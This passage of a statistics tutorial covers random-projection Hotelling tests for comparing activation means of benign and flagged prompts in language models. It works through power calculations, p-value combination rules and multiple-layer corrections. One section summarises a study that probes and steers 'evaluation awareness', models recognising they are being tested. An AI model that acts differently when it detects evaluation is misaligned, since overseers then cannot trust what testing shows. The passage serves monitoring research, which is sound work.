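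Assuming that δᵀΣ⁻¹δ shrinks as n grows is a standard way to compare tests. If the shift stayed the same size, most tests would eventually have power close to 1, and a large-sample formula could not rank them. However, the assumption makes the formula inaccurate for shifts large enough to detect reliably with a hundred prompts.

### Why k is half of n

A larger k keeps more of the signal but makes the covariance estimate worse. When the neurons are independent with equal variance, Δ_k² is about (k/p)‖δ‖², so it grows in proportion to y. The second term of the formula is then proportional to

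$$y\sqrt{\frac{1-y}{2y}}=\sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{2}},$$

which is largest at y = 1/2. This is the reason for the recommended k = ⌊n/2⌋. Lopes and colleagues prove that this choice is best on average, for large samples, if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the mean shift is equally likely to point in any direction.

The second term is fairly flat near its peak, staying at 92% of its maximum at y = 0.3 or 0.7 and falling to 60% at 0.1 or 0.9. With n = 98, any k between about 30 and 70 gives nearly the same power when Σ is the identity. For other covariance matrices, the best k depends on Σ, which the researcher does not know, so Srivastava and colleagues call finding the optimum challenging. They also point out that k = 1 ignores correlations between neurons.

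Lopes and colleagues used simulations with p = 200 and 50 normally distributed vectors per group to compare k = 9, 29, 49, 68 and 88 (y = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). They ran each setting 2,000 times with a mean shift and 2,000 times without, and compared detection rates with false-alarm rates over all thresholds. The test did best with k = 49 when all variances were equal, and k = 49 was close to the best of the five when the variances fell rapidly from one direction to the next.

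The first result is hard to reconcile with the numbers printed for it, a variance of 50 in every direction and a shift of length 3. With these numbers, Δ_k² at k = 49 would be about 0.04, and the test would reject about 6% of the time at level 0.05. All five curves would then be close to the curve for random guessing, and 2,000 runs would hardly be enough to rank them. The 50 may be a misprint, since Lopes and colleagues set ‖Σ‖_F to 50 in their other simulations. Here, that would mean a variance of about 3.5 and a power of roughly a quarter.

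### An example with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts per group and activation vectors with p = 4,096, so n = 98 and k = 49. To keep the arithmetic simple, let Σ be the identity matrix, so the neurons are independent and each has variance 1. How far apart must the means be for the test to reject 80% of the time at level 0.05?

With κ = y = 1/2, the second term of the power formula is 1.75 Δ_k². For 80% power, this term must equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, so Δ_k² must be 1.42. Since Δ_k² is about (49/4,096)‖δ‖², the squared mean shift ‖δ‖² must be about 119.

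This is too optimistic. A mean shift raises the average of T_k², but it also makes T_k² more variable, and the formula ignores the second effect. Ouyang and colleagues derive a version for shifts that do not shrink to zero. It divides the whole expression inside Φ by

$$\sqrt{1+2\gamma+y\gamma^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\kappa(1-\kappa)\,\Delta_k^2}{y}.$$

At ‖δ‖² = 119, γ is 0.71 and the divisor is 1.64, which reduces the power from 80% to 70%. Reaching 80% power requires a ‖δ‖² of about 150.

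For normal data, we can calculate exactly how likely the test is to detect a difference. Given P, the quantity (n − k + 1)T_k²/(nk) follows a *noncentral* F distribution, the version of F that applies when the means differ, with k and n − k + 1 degrees of freedom. Its noncentrality parameter is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times Δ_k², here 25Δ_k². Most statistical software can compute the probability that this quantity exceeds the test's threshold.

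| Calculation | Power at ‖δ‖² = 119 | ‖δ‖² needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula of Lopes and colleagues | 80% | 119 |
| Correction by Ouyang and colleagues | 70% | 150 |
| Noncentral F distribution | 61% | 164 |

The corrected formula still gives a value that is too high because it treats the F distribution as normal. With 49 and 50 degrees of freedom, F is skewed to the right. The normal approximation gives a threshold of 1.47, but the true threshold is 1.60.

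A squared shift of 164 puts the group means 12.8 standard deviations apart. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 neurons would produce this distance. If the researcher had known the direction of the shift in advance, an ordinary t-test along it would have had 80% power with means only 0.57 standard deviations apart.

These figures use the average of Δ_k² over draws of P. In this example, the share of ‖δ‖² that the projection keeps follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (p − k)/2, as Ouyang and colleagues show in proving their bounds on Δ_k². Its mean is k/p, about 1.2%, and its standard deviation is about a fifth of that. At ‖δ‖² = 164, the test has 67% power when the share is one standard deviation below its mean and 89% when it is one standard deviation above. Averaged over all draws, the power is about 78%.

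### When neurons outpace prompts

Ouyang and colleagues show that the assumptions behind the power formula in many cases make its Δ_k² term too small to matter. Suppose that the variance of the activations in every direction stays between two fixed positive numbers as p grows. Then, by the bounds given earlier, Δ_k² is of the same order as (k/p)‖δ‖². Lopes and colleagues assume that δᵀΣ⁻¹δ shrinks to zero, so ‖δ‖² must also shrink to zero.

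The power depends on √n Δ_k², which is of order (n^{3/2}/p)‖δ‖² because k grows in proportion to n. If n grows no faster than p^{2/3}, then n^{3/2}/p stays bounded while ‖δ‖² goes to zero, so their product goes to zero and the power falls to the test's level, α. The formula of Lopes and colleagues remains correct in this case, but it only gives a power of α.

Ouyang and colleagues prove that the power approaches 1 under a stronger assumption about the shift, that ‖δ‖² becomes arbitrarily large compared with p/n^{3/2}. In the example, p/n^{3/2} is 4.2, and the shift needed for 80% power is 39 times that.

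The result concerns rates of growth. For a fixed p, the required shift falls smoothly as the number of prompts grows, so with p = 4,096 there is no sudden change when n passes p^{2/3} = 256. When Σ is the identity, ‖δ‖² can fall roughly in proportion to 1/n^{3/2}. With 500 prompts per group and k = 499, the noncentral F distribution gives 80% power when the means are about 2 standard deviations apart, a squared shift of about 4, compared with 164 for 50 prompts per group.

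A small n does not rule out detecting a strong shift either. Ouyang and colleagues applied the single-projection test to gene-expression data from breast-cancer patients, with 2,905 features per patient, for which p^{2/3} is about 204. They repeatedly compared a random subset of patients whose cancer had not returned within five years with a random subset of patients whose cancer had spread within four. The test rejected in 21.6% of 1,000 draws with 20 and 15 patients (n = 33), and in 62.2% with 50 and 30 (n = 78). Both rates are well above 5%, but they describe this data set rather than breast cancer in general, because the second group had only 57 patients and the draws therefore overlap heavily.

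### A few dominant directions

The p^{2/3} limit assumes that no direction has a variance vastly larger than any other, which is unlikely to be true of activations. Suppose instead that ten directions have variance 1,000 and the remaining 4,086 have variance 1, still with 50 prompts per group and k = 49.

The total variance is now 14,086 instead of 4,096. Along a single random direction, most of the noise comes from the ten dominant directions. But all 49 projected numbers contain noise from the same ten sources, so weighted combinations of them can cancel it. Cancelling it uses ten dimensions and leaves 39 independent combinations without dominant noise. Hotelling's test uses the projected covariance matrix, so it finds such combinations as far as the sample allows. With k = 10 or less, complete cancellation would be impossible.

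The projection therefore keeps about 1.0% of ‖δ‖² for a mean shift in one of the 4,086 quiet directions, slightly less than the 1.2% it kept when Σ was the identity. The means must be about 14 standard deviations apart for the test to have 80% power.

If the shift is instead along one of the ten dominant directions, the projection keeps about 90% of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, because that direction contributes a lot to each of the 49 random sums. The means then need to be only about 1.5 standard deviations apart for the test to detect the shift. The p^{2/3} limit can therefore fail to hold when a few directions dominate, because the projection can keep nearly all of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, even when it is small, instead of a fraction k/p.

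However, the standard deviation is much larger along a dominant direction than along a quiet one. Along a dominant direction, 1.5 standard deviations is a distance of about 46 in the units of the activations, while 14 standard deviations along a quiet direction is a distance of 14. The test therefore finds a shift in the quiet direction more easily when the shifts have equal length, even though it finds one in the dominant direction more easily when they have equal size in covariance units.

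Lopes and colleagues note that Δ_k² depends on the orientation of δ relative to the eigenvectors of Σ, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently. To avoid favouring any orientation, they average over all of them. For a shift in a uniformly random direction, their longer paper proves that Δ_k² is, with probability approaching 1, at least

$$c\,\frac{k}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

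where c is any constant below (1 − √(k/p))² in the limit. The bound contains the total variance, so a few very large variances do little damage if the total stays moderate. Ouyang and colleagues' lower bound has pλ_max in its place, which is 4,096,000 in the example, compared with a total variance of 14,086.

The proof also requires the ratio of the average variance to the smallest to be small compared with √k, which is only 7 when k = 49. This condition is demanding for activations because their smallest variances may be close to zero.

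Lopes and colleagues simulated the effect with p = 200, 50 vectors per group and randomly oriented shifts of length 1. In one set of covariance matrices, 65 directions had more than a tenth of the largest variance, and in the other, 29 did. The test detected the shift more easily in the second set, and correlation between the variables made almost no difference. Part of the gain comes from scaling both sets to the same ‖Σ‖_F, which left the second with a total variance of about 250, compared with 367 for the first.

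A real difference between benign and flagged prompts does not point in a random direction, but it may not lie in a dominant direction either. In Llorente-Saguer's small models, very little of the shift lay in dominant directions.

### One random direction and forty-nine

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) directly measured how little one random direction reveals. They studied *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They fitted a direction to 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or ordinary use, then projected the last-token activations of 100 benchmark prompts and 100 real user prompts onto it.

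Heidari and colleagues measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. At the best layer, the fitted direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 in every model. When they replaced the fitted direction with random directions, ten per layer, the AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of all six models.

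The narrow spread of the results around 0.5 shows that individual random directions hardly separated the groups. The average of 0.5 alone does not show this. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so the average would be 0.5 even if every random direction separated the groups well.

A random-projection test may still detect a difference in the same activations. In the example where Σ is the identity and ‖δ‖² is 164, the means are about 0.2 standard deviations apart along a typical random direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.56, or 0.44 if the direction points the other way. A test with k = 1 would reject only about 16% of the time. But 49 of these directions together have a Δ_k² of about 1.96, so the means are 1.4 standard deviations apart along the best combination of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. The test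 with k = 49 rejects about 78% of the time.

In that example, the 49 squared gaps add up. With ten dominant directions, the joint test also gains power by cancelling noise that the projections share. For a shift of squared length 200 in a quiet direction, the squared gap along one random direction is about 200/14,086 = 0.014. If the 49 projected numbers were uncorrelated, their squared gaps would add up to 0.70. Because they are correlated and the test uses the correlations, Δ_k² is about 1.96, nearly three times as large.

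### Measuring power by planting a shift

These calculations don't give the power for a particular layer of a particular model, because Σ is unknown and activations are not exactly normal. A researcher can measure the power by adding a known shift to real activations and counting how often the test detects it.

The method needs a pool of benign activation vectors, ideally several times as many as the two groups together. In each run, the researcher draws n₁ + n₂ vectors from the pool at random, splits them into two groups, and adds cv to every vector in one group, where v is a unit vector and c is the size of the shift. The researcher then draws a new P and applies the test. The share of runs in which the test rejects estimates the power. With 1,000 runs, the estimate's standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

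Trying many sizes takes little more computation than trying one, because the projected covariance matrix is the same for every size c. Adding a constant vector to every activation in a group moves the group's mean but leaves its scatter unchanged.

```
input: B (pool of benign vectors), n1, n2, k, alpha,
       v (direction of length 1), sizes, R (number of runs)

n = n1 + n2 - 2
threshold = k*n/(n-k+1) * Fquantile(1-alpha, k, n-k+1)

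repeat R times:
    X, Y = random disjoint sets of n1 and n2 vectors from B
    P = new k × p matrix of independent N(0,1) numbers
    U = X Pᵀ;  V = Y Pᵀ
    d = mean(U) - mean(V)
    C = pooled covariance of U and V
    for c in sizes:
        e = d + c * (P v)
        T2 = n1*n2/(n1+n2) * (e · solve(C, e))
        if T2 >= threshold: hits[c] += 1

power[c] = hits[c] / R
```

The list of sizes should include zero. With c = 0, both groups come from the same pool, so the rejection rate estimates the test's level and should be close to α. If it is far from α, the researcher should not read the other rates as the power of a test at level α.

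Because the direction of the shift matters so much, one choice of v is not enough. Lopes and colleagues drew a new random direction for each simulated data set, which measures average performance. For activations, shifts along two other directions are also useful to plant, namely the direction in which benign prompts vary most and the difference between the benign and flagged means in a separate set of prompts. The difference in means is the most relevant if the flagged prompts in the separate set resemble the ones under test.

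The size c also needs a meaningful unit. One option is the standard deviation of the benign activations along v. Another comes from *steering*, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues averaged each prompt's activation vectors over its tokens and used the average length of these averaged vectors as their unit. They added between −1 and 1 units along their fitted direction. In the four models they steered, this raised the average score for openly mentioning a test by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. If a researcher plants shifts in the same unit, the power curve shows whether the test can detect a shift as large as one known to change what a model writes.

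With a large pool, the researcher can also calculate the power for any planted shift. The matrix PΣPᵀ is only k × k, so when k = 49, a few thousand benign prompts are enough to estimate it well, though not enough to estimate Σ. The researcher can put this estimate into the definition of Δ_k² and calculate the power from the noncentral F distribution. If the calculated power clearly differs from the measured power, the projected activations are probably not close enough to normal for the formula to be accurate.

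Planting a shift moves every vector in a group by the same amount, so the measured power does not account for any difference in spread between real flagged prompts and benign ones. A researcher with enough flagged prompts from another source can instead draw one group from the flagged prompts and one from the benign ones, as Ouyang and colleagues did with the cancer patients. This gives the rejection rate for a real difference, but only for one of that size and direction.

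## Combining many random projections

A test with one random projection has an exact level, but its p-value depends on which random matrix is drawn. In the four-neuron example, two projections gave p-values of 0.11 and 1 for the same prompts. Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining exchangeable p-values*, discuss the same problem in tests that split a data set at random, where it is called the *p-value lottery*.

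### How much depends on the seed

In high dimensions, the p-value can depend more on the seed than on the prompts. In the earlier example, there are 50 prompts per group, p = 4,096, k = 49, and the neurons are independent with variance 1. With so many neurons, the prompts' deviations from their group means have nearly predictable lengths and angles, and so does the difference between the sample means. Any data set is therefore almost a rotated copy of any other. Rotating the data doesn't change the distribution of a Gaussian projection, so the p-value depends almost entirely on P. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-values from two projections of the same data have a correlation of only about 0.006.

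Suppose the squared mean shift is 164, which gives a single projection about 78% power. On almost any data set, about 78% of seeds then lead to a rejection, so two researchers who test the same activations with different seeds will disagree about a third of the time.

A researcher who tries several seeds and reports the smallest p-value gets an error rate much higher than 5%. If the p-values are nearly independent, the smallest of ten falls below 0.05 in about 40% of data sets without any mean shift, and the smallest of twenty in about 64%. Trying more seeds would not raise the error rate if all the projections gave the same p-value, but the researcher usually doesn't know how strongly the p-values depend on each other. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest of K p-values by K. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) explains that the result is a valid p-value, however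 the K p-values depend on each other. Someone who tried ten seeds can therefore report ten times the smallest p-value. Other rules also use the rest of the p-values.

### Averaging the statistic and shuffling the labels

One remedy is to average T_k² over many projections. Each T_k² has a known null distribution, but the average does not, because the statistics all come from the same prompts and their dependence varies with Σ. *A high-dimensional two-sample test for the mean using random subspaces* (Thulin, 2013) gets the threshold from a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels several hundred times, recomputes the average each time, and counts how often a shuffled average is at least as large as the observed one. The threshold is valid for any Σ if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

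Thulin used 100 projections and 500 shuffles, which required inverting 50,000 matrices of size k × k. With p = 200 and k = 50, this took 61 seconds on one processor core and 3 seconds on 32 cores.

Most of these inversions are avoidable. The scatter of all the projected vectors around their overall mean does not depend on the labels. If A is this total scatter matrix for one projection and d the difference between the projected group means, then

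$$T_k^2=\frac{n\,u}{1-u},\qquad u=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^\top A^{-1}d.$$

The program needs to factorise A only once per projection, so 100 factorisations replace the 50,000 inversions.

```
input: X (n1 × p), Y (n2 × p), k, m projections, R shuffles, seed

Z = X and Y stacked                        # (n1+n2) × p
for b in 1..m:
    P = new k × p matrix of independent N(0,1) numbers
    U[b] = Z Pᵀ, minus its column means
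    A[b] = U[b]ᵀ U[b]                      # the same for all labellings

average(labels):
    for b in 1..m:
        d = group mean difference of U[b] under labels
        u = n1*n2/(n1+n2) * (d · solve(A[b], d))
        T2[b] = n * u / (1 - u)
    return mean(T2)

observed = average(true labels)
count = number of R random labellings with average(labels) >= observed
pvalue = (1 + count) / (1 + R)
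```

Thulin's last line instead divides the count by R, which gives zero when no shuffle reaches the observed value. Adding 1 counts the true labelling as one of the possible labellings and keeps the error rate at or below α.

Thulin prefers a version that replaces the Gaussian matrices with random subsets of k coordinates, because rescaling a variable then has no effect on the result. With 20 variables and five observations per group, the Gaussian version gave a p-value of 0.381 on the raw data and 0.003 after Thulin divided each variable by its standard deviation. Both p-values are valid, because the standard deviations were calculated from all the observations together and shuffling the labels doesn't change them. But a researcher who computes both and reports only the smaller one has an extra chance of a false positive.

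If only ten of 4,096 neurons shift, most random subsets of 49 neurons contain none of the ten, which lowers the average test statistic. Thulin's simulations do not show this drawback because they used 200 variables, so each subset of 49 contained about a quarter of them.

Those simulations covered three normal distributions and two heavy-tailed ones, with 1,000 data sets for each. With 50 observations per group, the Gaussian version had error rates of 4.6% to 5.9%, and the subset version had rates of 4.9% to 6.6%.

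### RAPTT's simulated cutoff

Srivastava and colleagues average the p-values instead. Their test, RAPTT (random projection t-test), rejects when the average over m projections falls below a cutoff. They get the cutoff by simulating normal data with no mean shift, using any convenient covariance matrix, such as the identity. Their Theorem 2 is supposed to justify this choice. It states that as m grows, the null distribution of the average p-value does not depend on Σ.

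This can't be right. Each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, so its variance is 1/12. If ρ is the correlation between the p-values from two projections of the same data, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{12}\left[\frac1m+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\rho\right],$$

which approaches ρ/12 as m grows. The theorem therefore requires ρ to be the same for every Σ.

Suppose Σ has large variance in k directions and almost none in the others. Each projection then produces k weighted sums of practically the same k underlying numbers. Hotelling's statistic does not change when an invertible matrix mixes its inputs, so nearly every projection gives the same T_k² and the same p-value. Then ρ is close to 1 and the average p-value is almost uniform between 0 and 1, so the correct cutoff at level 0.05 is about 0.05.

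When Σ is the identity and p is much larger than n, ρ is close to 0 and the average stays near 1/2. For p = 4,096, 50 prompts per group and k = 49, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.022 when m is large, and the simulated cutoff is about 0.46. If a researcher used that cutoff on data with k dominant directions, the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 46% of the time.

Less extreme covariance matrices also raise the error rate. In the earlier example with ten directions of variance 1,000 and 4,086 of variance 1, all the projections share the ten dominant directions but differ otherwise. The correlation ρ is about 0.11, which raises the standard deviation of the average p-value to roughly 0.1. The cutoff of 0.46 would then give an error rate of around 30%. The covariance of activations is probably closer to this example than to the identity.

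The error is in the appendix, where Srivastava and colleagues try to show that every moment of the average does not depend on Σ. They correctly prove that each p-value is uniform for any fixed projection matrix. But the second moment involves the product of two p-values computed from the same data with different matrices, and higher moments involve longer products. The expected value of such a product depends on the joint distribution of the p-values, and so on Σ, but the proof treats it as if it followed from the distribution of each p-value alone.

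The problem is slightly visible in their simulations. They tested four covariance matrices at two values of the dimension p, with two types of projection matrix, and used the same cutoff for all four covariance matrices. The identity had the lowest error rate in all four combinations of dimension and projection type. With p = 200 and dense projections, the rates ranged from 3.4% for the identity to 6.3% for a matrix with correlated neighbours, each with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. None of the four matrices had just a few dominant directions (their effective dimensions ranged from about 78 to 1,000), so the simulations did not include the covariance matrices for which the cutoff fails badly.

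Part of the theorem holds. Under the null hypothesis, the average p-value has mean 1/2 for every Σ, and its distribution does not depend on the common mean or on the overall scale of Σ. With Gaussian or uniformly random projections, rotating Σ does not change the distribution either, so it depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues of Σ. A simulated cutoff is correct if the simulation uses the right relative sizes, but these are hard to estimate from a hundred prompts. Computing the cutoff from shuffled labels avoids having to estimate them.

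Later papers have adopted the method. *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (2014) uses the averaged p-value to test the structure of prediction models. In *Covariance matrix testing in high dimension using random projections*, Ayyala, Ghosh and Linder (2020) state a similar theorem for a test of whether two groups have equal covariance matrices, and simulate the test's cutoff using identity covariance matrices. The same counterexample applies, because their statistic, Box's M, is also unaffected by invertible mixing. They simulated the two-sample error rate only with identity matrices, the one case where this cutoff is certain to be right.

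Ayyala and colleagues also repeatedly drew two groups of 40 patients from the same stage of breast cancer, so any rejection was an error. The error rate was very low for two stages but too high for the third. They attribute the high rate to differences among the patients in that stage. A cutoff simulated under the wrong covariance matrix could have the same effect, as could non-normal data, since the p-values assume normality.

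At least one result obtained with RAPTT holds despite the flaw. For 40 tumour and 22 normal colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes, Srivastava and colleagues simulated a cutoff of 0.4259 for the average p-value. The average was about 0.0045, small enough to reject even under a rule that makes no assumption about dependence between the p-values.

### Twice the average p-value

Vovk and Wang cite a 1982 result by Rüschendorf that twice the average of any set of valid p-values is a valid p-value, however the original p-values depend on each other. For the colon data, twice the average is about 0.009. Twice the median is also a valid p-value.

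The factor of 2 is needed because the p-values may depend on each other in any way. For example, the p-values from different seeds might scatter evenly between 0 and 0.1 in one data set out of ten, and between 0.1 and 1 in the other nine. A single p-value is then uniform, as it should be, but the average of many is about 0.05 in a tenth of all data sets. A rule that rejected whenever the plain average was at most 0.051 would therefore have an error rate of about 10%.

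For most activations, the rule is far too cautious. It rejects at level 0.05 only if the average p-value is at most 0.025, but in the identity example the average rarely falls below 0.46 by chance. Even when all the projections give the same p-value, the rule doubles it, although it was already correct.

Several papers try to recover some of the lost power. Gasparin and colleagues use the fact that p-values from repeated random draws are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. They prove that a researcher can report twice the smallest running average of the p-values and still control the error rate, provided the p-values stay in the order they were drawn. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.10, the running averages are 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07, so this rule gives 0.02, whereas twice the overall average is 0.14. However, the rule brings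 back some of the dependence on random seeds, because the first few can heavily affect the result.

*Testing with p\*-values* (2020) replaces the fixed threshold for the average, α/2, with a random number between 0 and 2α. The random threshold is higher than α/2 three quarters of the time, but it makes the decision depend on another random draw. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) estimates the null distribution of the average from subsamples of the data. According to Gasparin and colleagues, this method should be more powerful than their rule when the additional assumptions of subsampling hold, but it needs more computation and its guarantee applies only to large samples.

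### The Cauchy combination

Ouyang and colleagues combine the p-values p₁, …, p_B from B projections in a way that requires neither shuffling nor a simulated cutoff:

$$T_{\text{C}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\tan\!\big\{\pi(\tfrac12-p_b)\big\},\qquad p_{\text{C}}=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T_{\text{C}}}{\pi}.$$

The tangent turns a uniform p-value into a variable with a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.01 becomes about 32 and 0.001 becomes about 318. The test rejects at level 0.05 when the average of the transformed p-values is at least 6.31.

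If all B p-values are equal, averaging their transformed values and converting back returns the same p-value, so the combined test is exact. It is also exact if the p-values are independent, because the average of independent standard Cauchy variables is standard Cauchy. With normal variables, the spread of the average would depend on how strongly they are correlated.

The Cauchy combination test averages transformed p-values, and small p-values dominate that average. Combining 0.001 with nine p-values of 0.5 gives 0.01, the same as Bonferroni, while twice the average p-value would be 0.90. P-values near 1 have the opposite effect, so 0.99 cancels 0.01.

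The theory for cases between independence and full agreement relies on three conditions:

- The activation vectors in both groups are normal with the same invertible Σ.
- The projection matrices are independent and Gaussian, with k < n.
- The variance in every direction stays between two fixed positive numbers as p grows.

Ouyang and colleagues prove that very large values of T_k² then rarely occur in two projections at once. For fixed n and B, the probability that T_C exceeds a very high threshold therefore approaches the Cauchy value if p is large compared with the logarithm of the threshold. The theorem covers very small p-values but gives little information about accuracy at level 0.05. Activations with a few dominant directions may also violate the third condition.

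Simulations show how the test behaves at level 0.05. With B = 50 and 2,000 runs per setting, Ouyang and colleagues found error rates between 4.2% and 8.65% for normal data. The highest rate occurred with 100 observations per group and p = 200. The results for this group size, where k = 99, are:

| p | Error rate, all pairs of variables equally correlated | Error rate, correlation fading with distance |
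| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.35% | 5.45% |
| 200 | 8.65% | 8.00% |
| 500 | 6.15% | 6.75% |
| 1,000 | 5.45% | 6.40% |
| 2,000 | 5.20% | 5.25% |

The two exact cases explain this pattern. When p = 100, a projection to 99 dimensions keeps almost the whole space, so the p-values are nearly identical. When p = 2,000, the projections overlap little, and the p-values are almost independent. The error rate is highest between these two values of p. The equally correlated data violate the third condition because the variance in one direction grows with p, but this had little effect.

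A few dominant directions can produce the same intermediate dependence even when p is in the thousands. In the ten-direction example, ρ is about 0.11, close to its value for 50 observations per group and p = 200. The simulated error rates in that second setting were 7.15% and 7.45%, so a similar rate is a reasonable guess for such activations. This is higher than ideal but much lower than 30%. For data from a heavy-tailed t distribution, the error rates were between 2.2% and 5.85%, so the test was mostly too cautious.

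Ouyang and colleagues also propose a version for sparse signals, where the means differ in only a few coordinates. It finds the largest difference between the group means in any coordinate, relative to its standard deviation, and adds √n to T_C if this difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold grows with n and p, so that chance differences should rarely exceed it in large samples.

In small samples, the bonus often appears by chance. With 15 observations per group, p = 2,000, and correlation that faded with distance, it appeared in 73% of runs without any mean shift. The error rate was 21%, and the highest in any setting was 21.25%, also with 15 per group. The rate was not higher because the bonus was only √28, or about 5.3. Rejection requires a total of 6.31, so T_C had to make up the difference. With 50 per group, the bonus is √98, or about 9.9, which is usually enough to reject on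 its own. But it appeared by chance in fewer than 2% of runs at that sample size, and the error rate was at most 9.15%. The bonus also noticeably increased power with 50 per group when p was 1,000 and the groups differed in five coordinates.

### How much power combining adds

Combining projections can greatly reduce the mean shift needed for detection, because a single projection loses most of the squared shift but other projections keep different parts of it. The approximate figures below are for the identity example, with p = 4,096 and 50 prompts per group.

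| Rule | Squared mean shift needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| One projection | 164 |
| Twice the average p-value, many projections | about 205 |
| Cauchy combination, 50 projections | 40 to 50 |
| Average p-value with a permutation threshold, 100 projections | about 16 |
| Average p-value with a permutation threshold, 1,000 projections | about 10 |

Twice the average p-value does worse than a single projection because it is small only when nearly all the projections give small p-values. The average varies little by chance, so a threshold set by permutation can detect a small drop in it. In this example, a drop from 0.50 to 0.46 is significant even if no single projection looks unusual.

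Thulin found that using more than 100 projections hardly increased power, but each projection in those simulations kept about a quarter of the 200 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, using 1,000 projections instead of 100 still makes a clear difference. Projecting 100 prompts 1,000 times takes about 20 billion multiplications, only a few times as many as running an 8-billion-parameter model on one token. The shuffles then reuse the projected values.

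Combining projections helps less when some directions dominate the variance, because all the projections share the noise from those directions. With ten dominant directions and a shift in a low-variance direction, averaging with a permutation threshold lowers the required squared shift from about 200 to roughly 50.

Ouyang and colleagues prove that the power of the Cauchy combination approaches 1 under the same condition as the power of a single-projection test. In their simulations with weakly correlated data, the combination was clearly more powerful than the single-projection test. It also rejected the null hypothesis more often on the breast-cancer data.

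### Many layers and token positions

All the random projections of one layer's activations test the same hypothesis, that the two groups' means are equal in that layer. P-values from 32 layers are for 32 different hypotheses, because the means may differ in layer 20 but not in layer 3. The same applies to token positions.

The rules for combining projections are therefore unsuitable for finding which layers differ. If one layer has a p-value of 0.0001 and 31 others have 0.5, the average is 0.48, which hides the difference. The Cauchy combination gives about 0.003, but this is only evidence that the groups differ in at least one layer. To identify the layers, the researcher should first combine the p-values from each layer's projections into one, then correct for the number of layers.

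Thulin mentions Holm's method and resampling for the corresponding problem in genetics, where researchers test many sets of genes. Holm's method sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/L, the next with α/(L − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects the hypotheses that came before it. The probability of any false rejection is then at most α, however the layers depend on each other.

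For 32 layers and α = 0.05, Holm's method rejects nothing unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/32, or about 0.00156. A permutation test with 500 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1/501, or about 0.002, so it can never lead to a rejection. A rejection requires at least 639 shuffles for 32 layers, and at least 3,199 for 32 layers at five token positions each.

Holm's method also does not account for similarity between layers. Neighbouring layers often have similar activations and similar p-values because they share one residual stream. If all 32 layers gave identical results, no correction would be needed, but Holm's method would still require the smallest p-value to be below 0.00156.

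The *maximum statistic* under permutation takes this similarity into account. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the prompts' group labels, using the same shuffled labels in every layer to preserve the dependence between layers, and records the largest statistic over all layers for each shuffle. A layer counts as different if its observed statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima. Similar layers tend to have their largest statistics in the same shuffles, so they raise the threshold less than unrelated layers would.

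The averaged T_k² is a poor choice for this comparison because its spread under the null hypothesis depends on Σ, which differs between layers. Layers with a few dominant directions would produce most of the large values and set a threshold that is too high for the others. To put the layers on a common scale, the researcher ranks each layer's averages from the true labelling and all the shuffles, from largest to smallest, and divides each rank by R + 1 to get a p-value. For every labelling, the researcher then records the smallest p-value over the layers. A layer's corrected p-value is the share of labellings whose smallest p-value is no larger than the layer's own. Thulin warns that resampling can take an extreme amount of computation when each p-value itself comes from a permutation test, but here the same shuffles are used to compute the p-values and to correct them.

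## Tests that do without random projection

Because S has no inverse, random projection shrinks it to a k × k matrix that can be inverted. The main alternatives keep all p coordinates and replace S⁻¹ with something else. Most use a statistic of the form dᵀMd, where d = X̄ − Ȳ is the difference between the sample means and M is a matrix that exists however few prompts there are. The choice of M largely determines which mean shifts the test can detect.

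### The identity matrix

Bai and Saranadasa use the identity matrix, which leaves the plain squared distance ‖d‖². Even when the two groups' true means are equal, sampling noise makes this distance average (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) tr(Σ). Their test subtracts an estimate of that amount and divides the result by its estimated standard deviation.

Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, avoid the subtraction by never multiplying a vector by itself:

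$$T=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}X_i^\top X_j}{n_1(n_1-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}Y_i^\top Y_j}{n_2(n_2-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}X_i^\top Y_j}{n_1n_2}.$$

The three terms estimate ‖μ₁‖², ‖μ₂‖² and −2μ₁ᵀμ₂, so T averages ‖δ‖². The test allows the two groups to have different covariance matrices. If they share Σ, its power for small shifts is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-z_\alpha+\frac{\kappa(1-\kappa)\,n\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt2\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F}\right).$$

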